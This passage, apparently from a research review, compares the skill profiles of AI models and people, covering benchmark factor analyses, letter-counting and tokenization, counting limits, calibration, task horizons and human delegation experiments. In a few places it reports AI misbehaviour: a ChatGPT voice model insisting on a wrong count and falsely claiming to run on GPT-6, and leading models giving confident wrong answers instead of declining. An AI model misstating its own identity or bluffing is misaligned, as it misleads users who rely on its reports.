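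Researchers can correct for this by predicting each model's score from its release date and then analyzing only how far the actual score is above or below the prediction. They can also predict the score from the number of parameters, as Kearns (2025) did in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* for 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Study | What the correction removes | Measure | Before | After |
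|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 model settings | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The general factor shrinks in each case but doesn't vanish. In Kearns's data, the remaining correlation is about the same as the correlation between human tests. Psychologists normally compare people with others of the same age, so the corrected numbers are also fairer to compare with human results. Zhu's estimate of a 14.9-point drop is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop.

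Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. The factor can still be real, because making a model larger may be what makes it better at many things. Similarly, newer models really are better, so correcting for release date also removes genuine progress. The uncorrected correlations apply to someone replacing a three-year-old model, who can expect improvement nearly everywhere, but someone choosing between two models released the same month should expect less agreement between benchmarks.

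Models' skills also don't all improve together over time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the rank correlation between models' release dates and their success when they had a large budget for reasoning. It was 0.94 for hacking exercises and 0.87 for very hard mathematics, but only 0.07 for HealthBench, which tests answers to questions about health. These results give users little support for assuming that when a new model is much better at coding, its medical advice has improved as much.

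Shared training data is harder to correct for. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. If those collections cover a wide range of subjects, a model that absorbs more of the text will improve at many subjects at once, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Developers also try to do well on the benchmarks their customers look at. If questions from several benchmarks have leaked into a model's training data, its scores on all of them will rise together.

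Models are also less independent of each other than people are. Many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names. Names are a crude way to tell whether two models are different, so their final 591 models probably provide less information than 591 people would. However, the results barely changed with looser rules for what counted as a duplicate.

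### Why the correlation doesn't justify the everyday inference

Even without these problems, model skills could correlate perfectly and still differ from people's. In the small table above, one factor accounts for all the variation, yet all three models do far worse on counting than on calculus, although people find counting easier. The strongest model gets 90% of the calculus questions right but only 40% of the counting questions.

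The analysis can't detect this because it starts by subtracting each column's average, which discards the fact that the models average 75% on calculus and 25% on counting. If every counting score were 55 points higher, the models would do better on average at counting than at calculus, but the correlation and the general factor would be exactly the same. Correlations between benchmarks therefore can't test the claim about which tasks are harder.

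A user who knew the whole table could predict a model's counting score exactly by subtracting 50 from its calculus score. But they could learn of that 50-point difference only from tests of models, not from experience with people. Someone who relied on experience with people would correctly predict which models count better but misjudge how well each one counts.

Users also see single answers, not benchmark scores. Suppose someone has one of the three models, doesn't know which, and sees it answer a calculus question correctly. By Bayes' rule, the chances that it is the weakest, middle or strongest model go from a third each to 60/225, 75/225 and 90/225, or about 27%, 33% and 40%. The expected success rate on counting becomes

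0.27 × 10% + 0.33 × 25% + 0.40 × 40% ≈ 27%

The estimate was 25% before the answer, so even with a perfect correlation, one right answer justifies raising it by only 2 percentage points. The evidence claim is true here, but nearly useless to a person who started out expecting the model to count as well as an adult.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that real models can have a strong general factor without sharing the human order of difficulty. Besides the factor analysis, they gave ten models and a small group of people versions of three tests that psychologists use to examine reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. They then compared how the models and people ranked the versions by difficulty, based on their performance. Any two people tended to have similar rankings, with a median rank correlation of 0.79. Two models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, matched people's rankings about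 as well (0.72 and 0.79). For the other eight, the correlation was around zero or negative. A negative correlation means that a model did relatively better on the versions people found harder.

One example is a memory game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens. People found it hard mainly because they had to remember which boxes they had opened, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, yet several still did very badly when the boxes appeared as an image. The study had only 11 human participants, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but it suggests that the strongest models may be moving toward the human order of difficulty, at least on tests like these.

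### People and models on the same scales

Most factor studies don't include people, so they can't directly show where the skill structures of models and people differ. In August 2026, other researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. On one popular set of four-option science questions, highly educated people from other fields get 22%, experts in the field 81%, and the best model about 95%. No single order of difficulty can fit both patterns, so the researchers could use a single scale only after leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

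They then gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. A benchmark has a weight a for each ability, a difficulty b, and a floor c for the score that guessing would achieve. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

where θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't choose the four abilities beforehand. They named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

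| Ability | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Ahead of all nine groups |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably ahead of average adults, level with or behind the other groups |
| Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Behind, but nobody had tested current models |

This is the clearest evidence against the ordering claim in these studies, because the analysis includes both people and models. The four-ability version also predicted scores it hadn't been fitted to far better than the single scale did.

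Every model since 2023 scores higher in science than every human group. This lead should be interpreted carefully, because it includes models that nobody would have trusted with research. The tests reward knowing a little about every part of a field, which no individual does. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in chemistry scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

The data are the weakest part of the index. Only 6% of the table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Ordinary people have mostly been tested on easy benchmarks and experts on hard ones, so the data barely show how the human groups compare with each other. To fill the gap, the researchers required experts to be at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every ability, and non-specialists to be at least as good as average adults. The ranking of these groups is therefore an assumption rather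 than a finding. The researchers also assumed that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Without these assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis settled on different sets of abilities.

Some of the human scores come from very small samples. On one visual puzzle test, the average adult's score is based on three volunteers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score for skilled non-specialists comes from a single computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics, and the score for experts comes from a single three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

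The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which suits an exam better than a job in which one missing skill spoils the result. The researchers tried to fit a version that required all the abilities at once, but the estimates did not converge.

Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, people were much weaker at long computer tasks, and the best models had not yet caught up with average adults on abstract puzzles. The exact rankings are therefore unreliable, as is the researchers' forecast that models will match experts on the puzzles by spring 2027. But the human groups hardly moved on science and moved further ahead on puzzles, so the reversal between science and puzzles holds whichever runs are right.

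## Checking whether tasks easy for people are easy for the model

Letter counting is the best-known task that nearly every adult can do but language models have failed. Researchers have also shown what goes wrong inside the model when it miscounts.

### Why models don't see letters

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that modern models choose their tokens with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text into a new token. After many thousands of merges, a common word may be a single token, while a rare one is still split into several.

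GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. Capital letters, spaces and punctuation can change the split. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing the word that use 22 different tokens between them, and a model has to learn the spelling of each token. The split also depends on the model. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that tokenizers cut "antidisestablishmentarianism" into four to nine tokens.

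So a model is a little like someone who has learned English entirely by ear and must pick up spelling from hearing people talk about it. Models do learn a good deal about spelling. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 fairly small models whose internal workings can be inspected. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict facts about a word from the numbers inside the model as it processed that word. Even when the model wasn't asked about spelling, the probes could identify the word's first, last and most frequent letters better than simple clues such as its length would allow.

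The probes couldn't read the word's length from its own tokens, however, only from the point where the model was about to answer a question about length. A model therefore seems to store some facts about spelling with the word and to work out others when asked. In the larger models, asking about spelling added more information late in the processing.

A model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on counting how often a letter appears in a word. The models had to answer immediately, without spelling the word out. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would have scored 33%, and the models did little better. Yet probes could often read the right count from the models' internal activations, and the paper traces part of the failure to late components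 that lowered the right answer's score.

Acharya and colleagues found that a probe can appear to detect a count when it is actually detecting something correlated with the count, such as the word's length. Datta and colleagues didn't run the usual control tests, so their probe result may have this problem. The evidence about the late components is somewhat stronger because it doesn't depend on probes.

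### How much tokens explain

Tokenization is the usual explanation for why models miscount letters, but early evidence for it was mixed. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on counting every letter in 10,000 words. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). This suggests that the models had trouble with counting as well as spelling.

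*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which models received words as single-character tokens. The models did no better than with ordinary tokens, and sometimes did worse. But they had been trained on ordinary tokens and had rarely seen words split this way, so the unfamiliar format may have offset any benefit.

Rabe and colleagues avoided this problem by training two versions of a small model from scratch on the same text in the same order. In one version, they added each token's spelling to the numbers that represent the token. That version counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other. Missing spelling information therefore caused some of the errors, but the version with that information still got almost three-quarters of the counts wrong. Neither version could spell any words backward.

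*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces (an average of 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English), so the individual letters are easier to access. There was no clear difference in most comparisons, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 where there was one. If models mainly struggled with unfamiliar text, the random strings should have been harder.

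The same researchers found that when models gave the length of an English word without reasoning first, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. The number of tokens may not explain the whole drop, because words with more tokens are also longer, and longer words take more counting. The comparison with random strings is better evidence about the effect of tokens because it holds length constant.

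### Is the strawberry problem over?

In late 2024, Fu and colleagues tested how well eight models could count the letters in words. The best, GPT-4o, miscounted at least one letter in 17% of words, and most of the others did so in more than half.

Strong models now have little trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". When Opper, an AI company, asked GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5, all four correctly answered three. But so many people have asked this question that a model may have memorized the answer. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that OpenAI celebrated ChatGPT's success with "strawberry" that April, and that users immediately switched to "cranberry". When TechRadar's editor tried it, GPT-5.5 counted two r's instead of three.

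Larni and colleagues tested more systematically how common such slips are. With four worked examples in the request, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, gave the length of a string correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a version with 2 billion parameters. The researchers also tested whether models could spot a given letter, recognize palindromes and pick the longest of several strings. Across these four tasks, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results.

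"AI can't count letters" is out of date as a general description of current models. Errors still occur occasionally, often from weaker models that users may not know they are using. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" has three e's, right after spelling the word with all four. It told the user that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later said that it was an older voice model, which could have passed the question to a stronger model but hadn't.

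The problem nearly disappears when a model can run code. The closest published comparison, *AI-rithmetic* (2026), is on addition. It reports that the accuracy of leading 2025 models fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. Gemini's remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. A user who sees only the final answer can't easily tell whether the model ran any code.

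### Easy tasks that 2026 models still fail

Counting many items without tools is still hard for models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They lengthened the row one item at a time and estimated each model's counting capacity, the length beyond which it was wrong more often than right.

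The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Claude Opus 5 reached 179 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. A model was nearly always correct up to its limit and nearly always wrong soon after. From the oldest models to the newest, the median capacity rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text a typical model could accept grew about 80-fold.

Letting models reason before answering didn't help on average. Across 77 models that could do the task with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero. Dai and Fan explain this by arguing that notes are useful only if you can tell which part of the row they refer to. Someone who writes "that's 40 so far" has to find the fortieth "a" again, and every "a" looks the same. In another task, the models had to keep track of objects as they swapped places, and they could go back to the written list of swaps.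 Reasoning increased the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6.

Dai and Fan write that a person with a pencil has no such limit, but they didn't test any people. A person could cross off each letter, though after several hundred they would probably slip too. The models fail in an unfamiliar way. People who lose count are usually off by a few, whereas beyond its limit Gemini 3.7 Flash was often off by exactly 100.

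Results for counting dots in pictures are similarly scattered. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Grok 4.20 could count up to 3 dots with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 mini up to 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to about 150. Asking Gemini 3.7 Flash to count step by step lowered its limit to 80, although the same advice would help most people.

Several models also did very badly at the picture version of the hidden-token memory game, which people found easy once they had a record of their moves.

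Models can also miss the point of a simple question. TechRadar's editor asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended walking, while Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car has to be there to get washed. One try per model can't show how often each gets this wrong.

### Recognizing what they don't know

An adult who can't answer a factual question will usually say so, at least when there is nothing to gain from bluffing. Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to measure whether models do the same. The questions all have answers, but no model knows all of them. For the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the company calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It published these rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has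 the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Wrong answers, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These are all leading models, so a user can't infer from a model's general ability whether it will decline questions it can't answer correctly. The chance that a given answer is wrong depends on both the rate and how many questions the model can answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. That is about 12 wrong answers, with 8 questions declined. If another answers 50 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, that is 2 wrong answers, with 48 declined. The second model's answers are more likely to be right, but it leaves far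 more questions unanswered.

A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so some of the difference between models may come from caution. To tell caution from self-knowledge, a tester would have to check how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly if pressed.

### Where the unevenness comes from

Tokenization explains some spelling errors, but it can't explain why a model's answer leaves out the need to bring the car to the car wash.

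Another possible cause is how often something appears in the text that models learn from. Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of a word had almost no effect on letter-counting errors, so familiarity with "strawberry" wouldn't have helped. Yank-Jacobs (2026) raises the same puzzle in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, since even the word's fragments must be familiar to a model. The frequency of particular answers may matter more. In the experiment by Datta and colleagues, some models answered "1" almost regardless of the word. In Dai and Fan's experiment, models that had lost count often guessed round numbers. GPT-4's trouble with counts that are less common numbers also fits this explanation.

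Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works well for mathematics and programming, but much less well for judging whether an explanation is tactful. It would explain why models have advanced so far in subjects that people find difficult. But it doesn't explain the mistakes in counting letters, because a computer can check those answers instantly. Developers could have trained models to count letters earlier, but perhaps had little reason to until people began posting screenshots of the mistakes.

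Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose a broader explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. Models learn mostly from what people write, and some of the mental work behind good writing leaves little trace in the text. Someone who checks a plan, notices a mistake and starts again usually publishes only the final version. Mineault and colleagues call these hidden mental functions cognitive dark matter. One is metacognition, which includes monitoring your own work and knowing what you are bad at.

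The researchers' main example is a small programming job. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practicing three chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. Each model tried ten times, and none could do it reliably. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but often set up impossible positions, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. One model had already loaded chess software that could have caught this error. When the researchers pointed out the errors to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it kept inventing positions in the same way.

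The researchers say a beginner might struggle with the code but would at least check that the puzzles worked. They didn't test any beginners, and they expect newer models to fix this failure. The voice model that spelled out four e's but counted three made a similar mistake, since it didn't use the evidence it had.

Mineault and colleagues also looked at 37 benchmarks that companies cited when launching GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all tested skills such as planning and logical reasoning, and very few tested cognitive flexibility or understanding other minds. If developers improve what they measure, the rarely tested skills will lag. This plausibly explains which weaknesses persist, but it remains untested. The researchers suggest training models on records of how people work, such as eye movements and spoken thoughts, to see whether the gaps close.

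### How far human difficulty predicts success

How hard people find a task might still be a good overall guide to whether a model can do it, despite a few surprising failures.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, tested this with three model families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models generally did worse on items that people find harder. But users could not count on a correct answer even on the easiest items, and larger models improved more on hard items than on easy ones. The larger models were also less likely than earlier models to avoid a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

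The evaluation organization METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, mostly in software, that it completes in half of its attempts. In the METR data that Mineault and colleagues used, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a newer set of tasks.

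For any one model, success falls as tasks get longer. The simplest reason is that there are more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. Mineault and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve, which can be written as

S(t) = 0.5^((t/t₅₀)^k)

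Here t is how long the task takes a person, t₅₀ is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, as in the simple model of steps. They estimated that k is about 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people, whose time horizon on METR's tasks was about 90 minutes. These numbers imply the following success rates.

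| Time the task takes a skilled person | Mythos | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 55% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 20% |

Mineault and colleagues emphasize that people's success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, which they attribute to people noticing and correcting their mistakes. But by the same numbers, Mythos does better than people at every length in the table. The slower decline could also be because some people in METR's tests were much more skilled than others, with the weaker ones failing early and the stronger ones still succeeding on long tasks.

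So models generally fail more often on longer tasks, and the ordering claim holds fairly well here. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because success can fall as tasks get harder and still be below 100% on the easiest ones. The fitted curve can't show errors on the easiest tasks, because its formula always gives 100% for a task that takes no time. METR's tasks also come mainly from a single field, and a user can't learn much about how a model will do on 10 minutes of counting from how it does on a 10-minute programming task.

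A model's counting capacity may have some connection to its time horizon. Dai and Fan found that models with a higher counting capacity tended to have longer time horizons, even after controlling for general capability (a correlation of 0.74 across 24 models). However, they found this while screening 66 benchmarks, and knowing a model's counting capacity didn't reliably improve predictions of its time horizon.

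Researchers can also compare how hard the same questions are for people and for models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics problems that many school students had attempted. They used probes on a model's internal activity, before it began its answer, to predict how hard each problem was for students and how often the model would solve it.

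Predictions of human difficulty were more accurate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, than predictions of the model's own success, at 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. The model also wrote longer answers to problems that students found hard, including ones it could solve easily. A long answer may therefore show users how hard a problem is for people rather than how likely the model is to fail.

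When the researchers let GPT-OSS-20B reason more, the correlation between human difficulty and the probe's estimate of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. They concluded that the two kinds of difficulty diverge as models reason more. Part of that drop may have come from the probe, because a less accurate estimate usually correlates less with anything, and the probe's predictions of the model's success got worse by about the same proportion, from 0.58 to 0.40.

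How hard people find a problem gives some indication of how likely a model is to solve it, if the comparison is between problems of the same kind, such as two competition questions or two programming jobs. It's a much weaker guide across different kinds of task. It can fail even within one subject, as it did for the 2023 version of ChatGPT on school mathematics.

### Could the prompt be to blame?

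A single failure may come from the wording of a request, the format of the input or the model's settings. Viral examples are especially poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a million people ask a question that a model gets right 99.9% of the time, about a thousand will get a wrong answer that they could post.

The wording of a prompt can have large effects on test results. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models had to report how many errors they found. Without a hint, GPT-5.4 reported about seven too many on average. When the prompt gave the correct number, the model's count was almost exactly right, and when the prompt gave a number two too high, its count was also two too high every time. Someone who saw only the results with the correct hint would have thought the model was excellent at finding errors.

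A model's settings also affect its accuracy, and not always as expected. In tests by Larni and colleagues, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%.

Dai and Fan measured how much a model's counting limit depends on format. One leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. They then tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in counting limit (on a logarithmic scale), and format on its own accounted for 6%. The best counters mostly stayed the best whatever the format. Writing the answer in words instead of digits made no consistent difference.

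So the limit's exact position depends partly on the prompt, but the limit itself isn't just an effect of one prompt. The 77% figure also depends on including models of very different ability. Among six open models with similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% of the variation and format for 30%. Someone choosing between two similar models could easily pick the wrong one after testing both with a single format.

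## Deciding which tasks to hand to the model

When a person and a model are good at different things, they get the most done if each task goes to whichever does it better. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people divide tasks this way, using easy problems from grade school mathematics and hard ones from high school. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while a version of ChatGPT solved 66% of each.

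Participants eventually had to choose who would solve ten problems of each kind. These are the numbers of correct answers they could expect.

| Who solves the problems | Easy | Hard | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans solve everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI solves everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans solve the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI solves the easy ones, humans the hard ones | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

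Handing everything to the AI yields 1.2 fewer correct answers than the best split, while not using it at all yields 4.3 fewer. The researchers chose these success rates to make handing over everything tempting. The totals also don't account for any difference in cost between human and AI work. If a person's time costs much more than using the AI, it could make sense to give the AI the easy problems too, even though it gets more of them wrong.

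### Why belief in a single ability leads to all or nothing

Suppose someone judges the AI on a single scale of ability (the ability model) and assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI. They start by giving it only the hard problems, and it solves 66% of them, while people solve 23%. They conclude that the AI is more capable than people and must be better at the easy problems too, so they hand those over as well. If the AI had done worse than people on the hard problems, they would have concluded that it was worse at everything and stopped using it, so neither result would lead them to keep giving it only the hard problems.

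Dreyfuss and Raux proved that for people who fully project human difficulty onto the AI, splitting the tasks is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. A choice is stable if it looks best given the person's beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of that choice as well as the person's assumptions allow.

Seeing the AI solve only 66% of the easy problems doesn't correct the person's mistake, because they have to explain its results on both easy and hard problems with one level of ability. In the logistic model described earlier, the ability that best fits 66% on both kinds of problem implies success rates of about 90% on the easy ones and 42% on the hard ones. Both are higher than the human rates, so the person keeps giving the AI everything. They attribute its extra failures on easy problems and extra successes on hard ones to luck.

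When there are equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the decision in the logistic model depends only on who gets more right in total, which can also make people reject a useful system. An AI that solved 45% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones would get 9.5 out of 20, less than the human total of 10.1. Someone who believed that a single ability determines performance on both kinds would refuse to use it, although giving it only the hard problems would raise the total to 12.8. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that as AI improves, projection first delays its adoption and then leads people to overuse it.

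Refusing to use the AI is always stable, because someone who never uses it never sees evidence that they have underestimated it.

### What people chose after 60 rounds

These conclusions are theoretical and apply to someone who projects completely and gets unlimited feedback. In the August 2024 experiment, participants practiced on 30 easy and 30 hard problems in random order. They gave each problem to a human or the AI, found out whether their pick had solved it, and earned 3 cents if it had. They then made the final choice, which could earn them up to $2.

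The researchers presented the AI to some participants as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. They presented the same AI to the others as a "black box", with no human references. They expected the human-like version to encourage projection, which would lead more people to hand over everything.

| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves everything | 34% | 15% |
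| Best split | 55% | 73% |

Most people in both groups found the best way to split the problems, which means few can have been projecting as completely as the theory assumes. But about a third of the people working with Morgan still gave it the easy problems, and the "black box" label roughly halved that share.

Each group had fewer than 60 people, so 34% and 15% are only about 20 and 9 people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 to 35 percentage points. The result for the best split is even more fragile, because if one fewer person in the black-box group had chosen it, the p-value would have risen from 0.046 to about 0.07.

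This was also the second attempt. The registered plan, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024), called for 150 to 160 people per group, and the researchers first recruited 150 and 159. In that larger sample, the black-box label also made people less likely to hand over everything, but not more likely to choose the best split. Many participants seemed not to realize which problems people found harder, so the researchers ran the smaller version with the problems labelled "grade school" and "high school". That was a sensible fix, but only the smaller sample showed an improvement in people's choices.

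It is also unclear whether the label reduced projection or just lowered people's opinion of the AI. Before practicing, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box to solve 75%. After 60 rounds, they put Morgan at 71%, about the same as humans (72%), and the black box at 61%, below humans (69%). If people thought Morgan and humans were equally good at the easy problems, many would naturally have picked Morgan. But the label's effect on handing over everything remained when the researchers controlled for people's initial expectations.

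The larger sample provides more direct evidence of projection. Before practicing, participants who rated Morgan 10 points higher on easy problems rated it about 4.5 points higher on hard ones, compared with 1.5 points for the black box. After the practice rounds, these figures had fallen to 2.6 and 0.7. So people were more inclined to expect an AI that was good at easy problems to be good at hard ones when it seemed human, though this tendency weakened once they had seen it work.

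Some participants may have given Morgan the easy problems because of bad luck rather than projection. On average, participants gave Morgan 14 of the 30 easy problems and humans the other 16. With so few results, chance can hide a 12-point difference. By a rough calculation, the AI would appear at least as good as humans about a quarter of the time, so even someone with no preconceptions could have drawn the wrong conclusion. But luck would have affected both groups about equally, so it can't explain the difference between them.

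People may also learn too little from the results they see. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction after feedback, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Participants who believed the assistant was more accurate handed it more decisions, while knowing more about AI had no reliable effect on delegation.

### Turning away from a chatbot that makes strange mistakes

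Projection can also lead people to use an AI system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a collection that people have already checked, so its typical mistake is to give good advice that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might conceivably misread the question that way. Recommending brands of baby food would be just as useless and much stranger.

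The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one of the two mistakes. Another 905 participants, nearly all parents or expecting a child, then read three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones, which were either both strange or both more understandable.

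Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. At the end, they could take a link to either Dewey or a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) used the chatbot.

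Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants infer too much from the strange answers. Dewey gives whichever answer scores highest on its own measure of similarity, which differs from a person's. A mistake that looks absurd to a parent is therefore weak evidence that Dewey is usually wrong, and most of its answers are very useful.

However, a parent who doesn't know how Dewey works could reasonably suspect that a chatbot which confuses car seats with baby food has a serious problem. People also may not have lost anything by choosing the articles, which were also free and of good quality. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that strange mistakes put people off than that people made worse choices because of them. It also used only five pairs of conversations, and other strange mistakes might have had a different effect.

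This result differs from that of the diagram experiment, in which errors on easy tasks barely lowered people's bids. The errors in that experiment followed a pattern that was easy to spot. People couldn't tell from two odd answers about parenting which questions to avoid, so the only obvious way to avoid more odd answers was to stop using Dewey altogether.

### Misjudging what AI can do at work

Professionals can make similar mistakes with tasks from their own jobs. In a 2023 field experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to Gans's summary, the AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that appeared similar. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the worse performance to consultants misjudging whether the model could do a task.

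GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment no longer shows which consulting tasks a model can do. It still shows that skilled people can do worse with a tool than without it, even in their own field. But the drop in performance doesn't explain why they trusted the tool. They might have assumed it could do the task because it had done well on similar ones, as they would with a colleague, or they might have been persuaded by well-written answers.

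People can also misjudge how much time AI saves, even after using it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer when they could use the tools, yet still believed afterward that AI had saved them time. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the developers' failure to notice it is more relevant to deciding what to delegate.

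*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar mistake on 24 short tasks. Participants expected AI to speed up 18 of them but expected help from another person to speed up only five, so they didn't think of the AI as just another helper. On average, they expected it to save 69 seconds per task. It actually saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no measurable difference on easy ones, so people who delegate easy tasks to save time may not save any.

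People consider more than speed and accuracy. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), they want more automation when they trust the AI, have used it for the task before or expect to save money, and less when they worry about losing personal fulfillment. Someone who enjoys writing birthday messages may keep writing them even if they believe a model would do it better. So people who keep a task for themselves haven't always underestimated the model.

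### When users can't see where the model is weak

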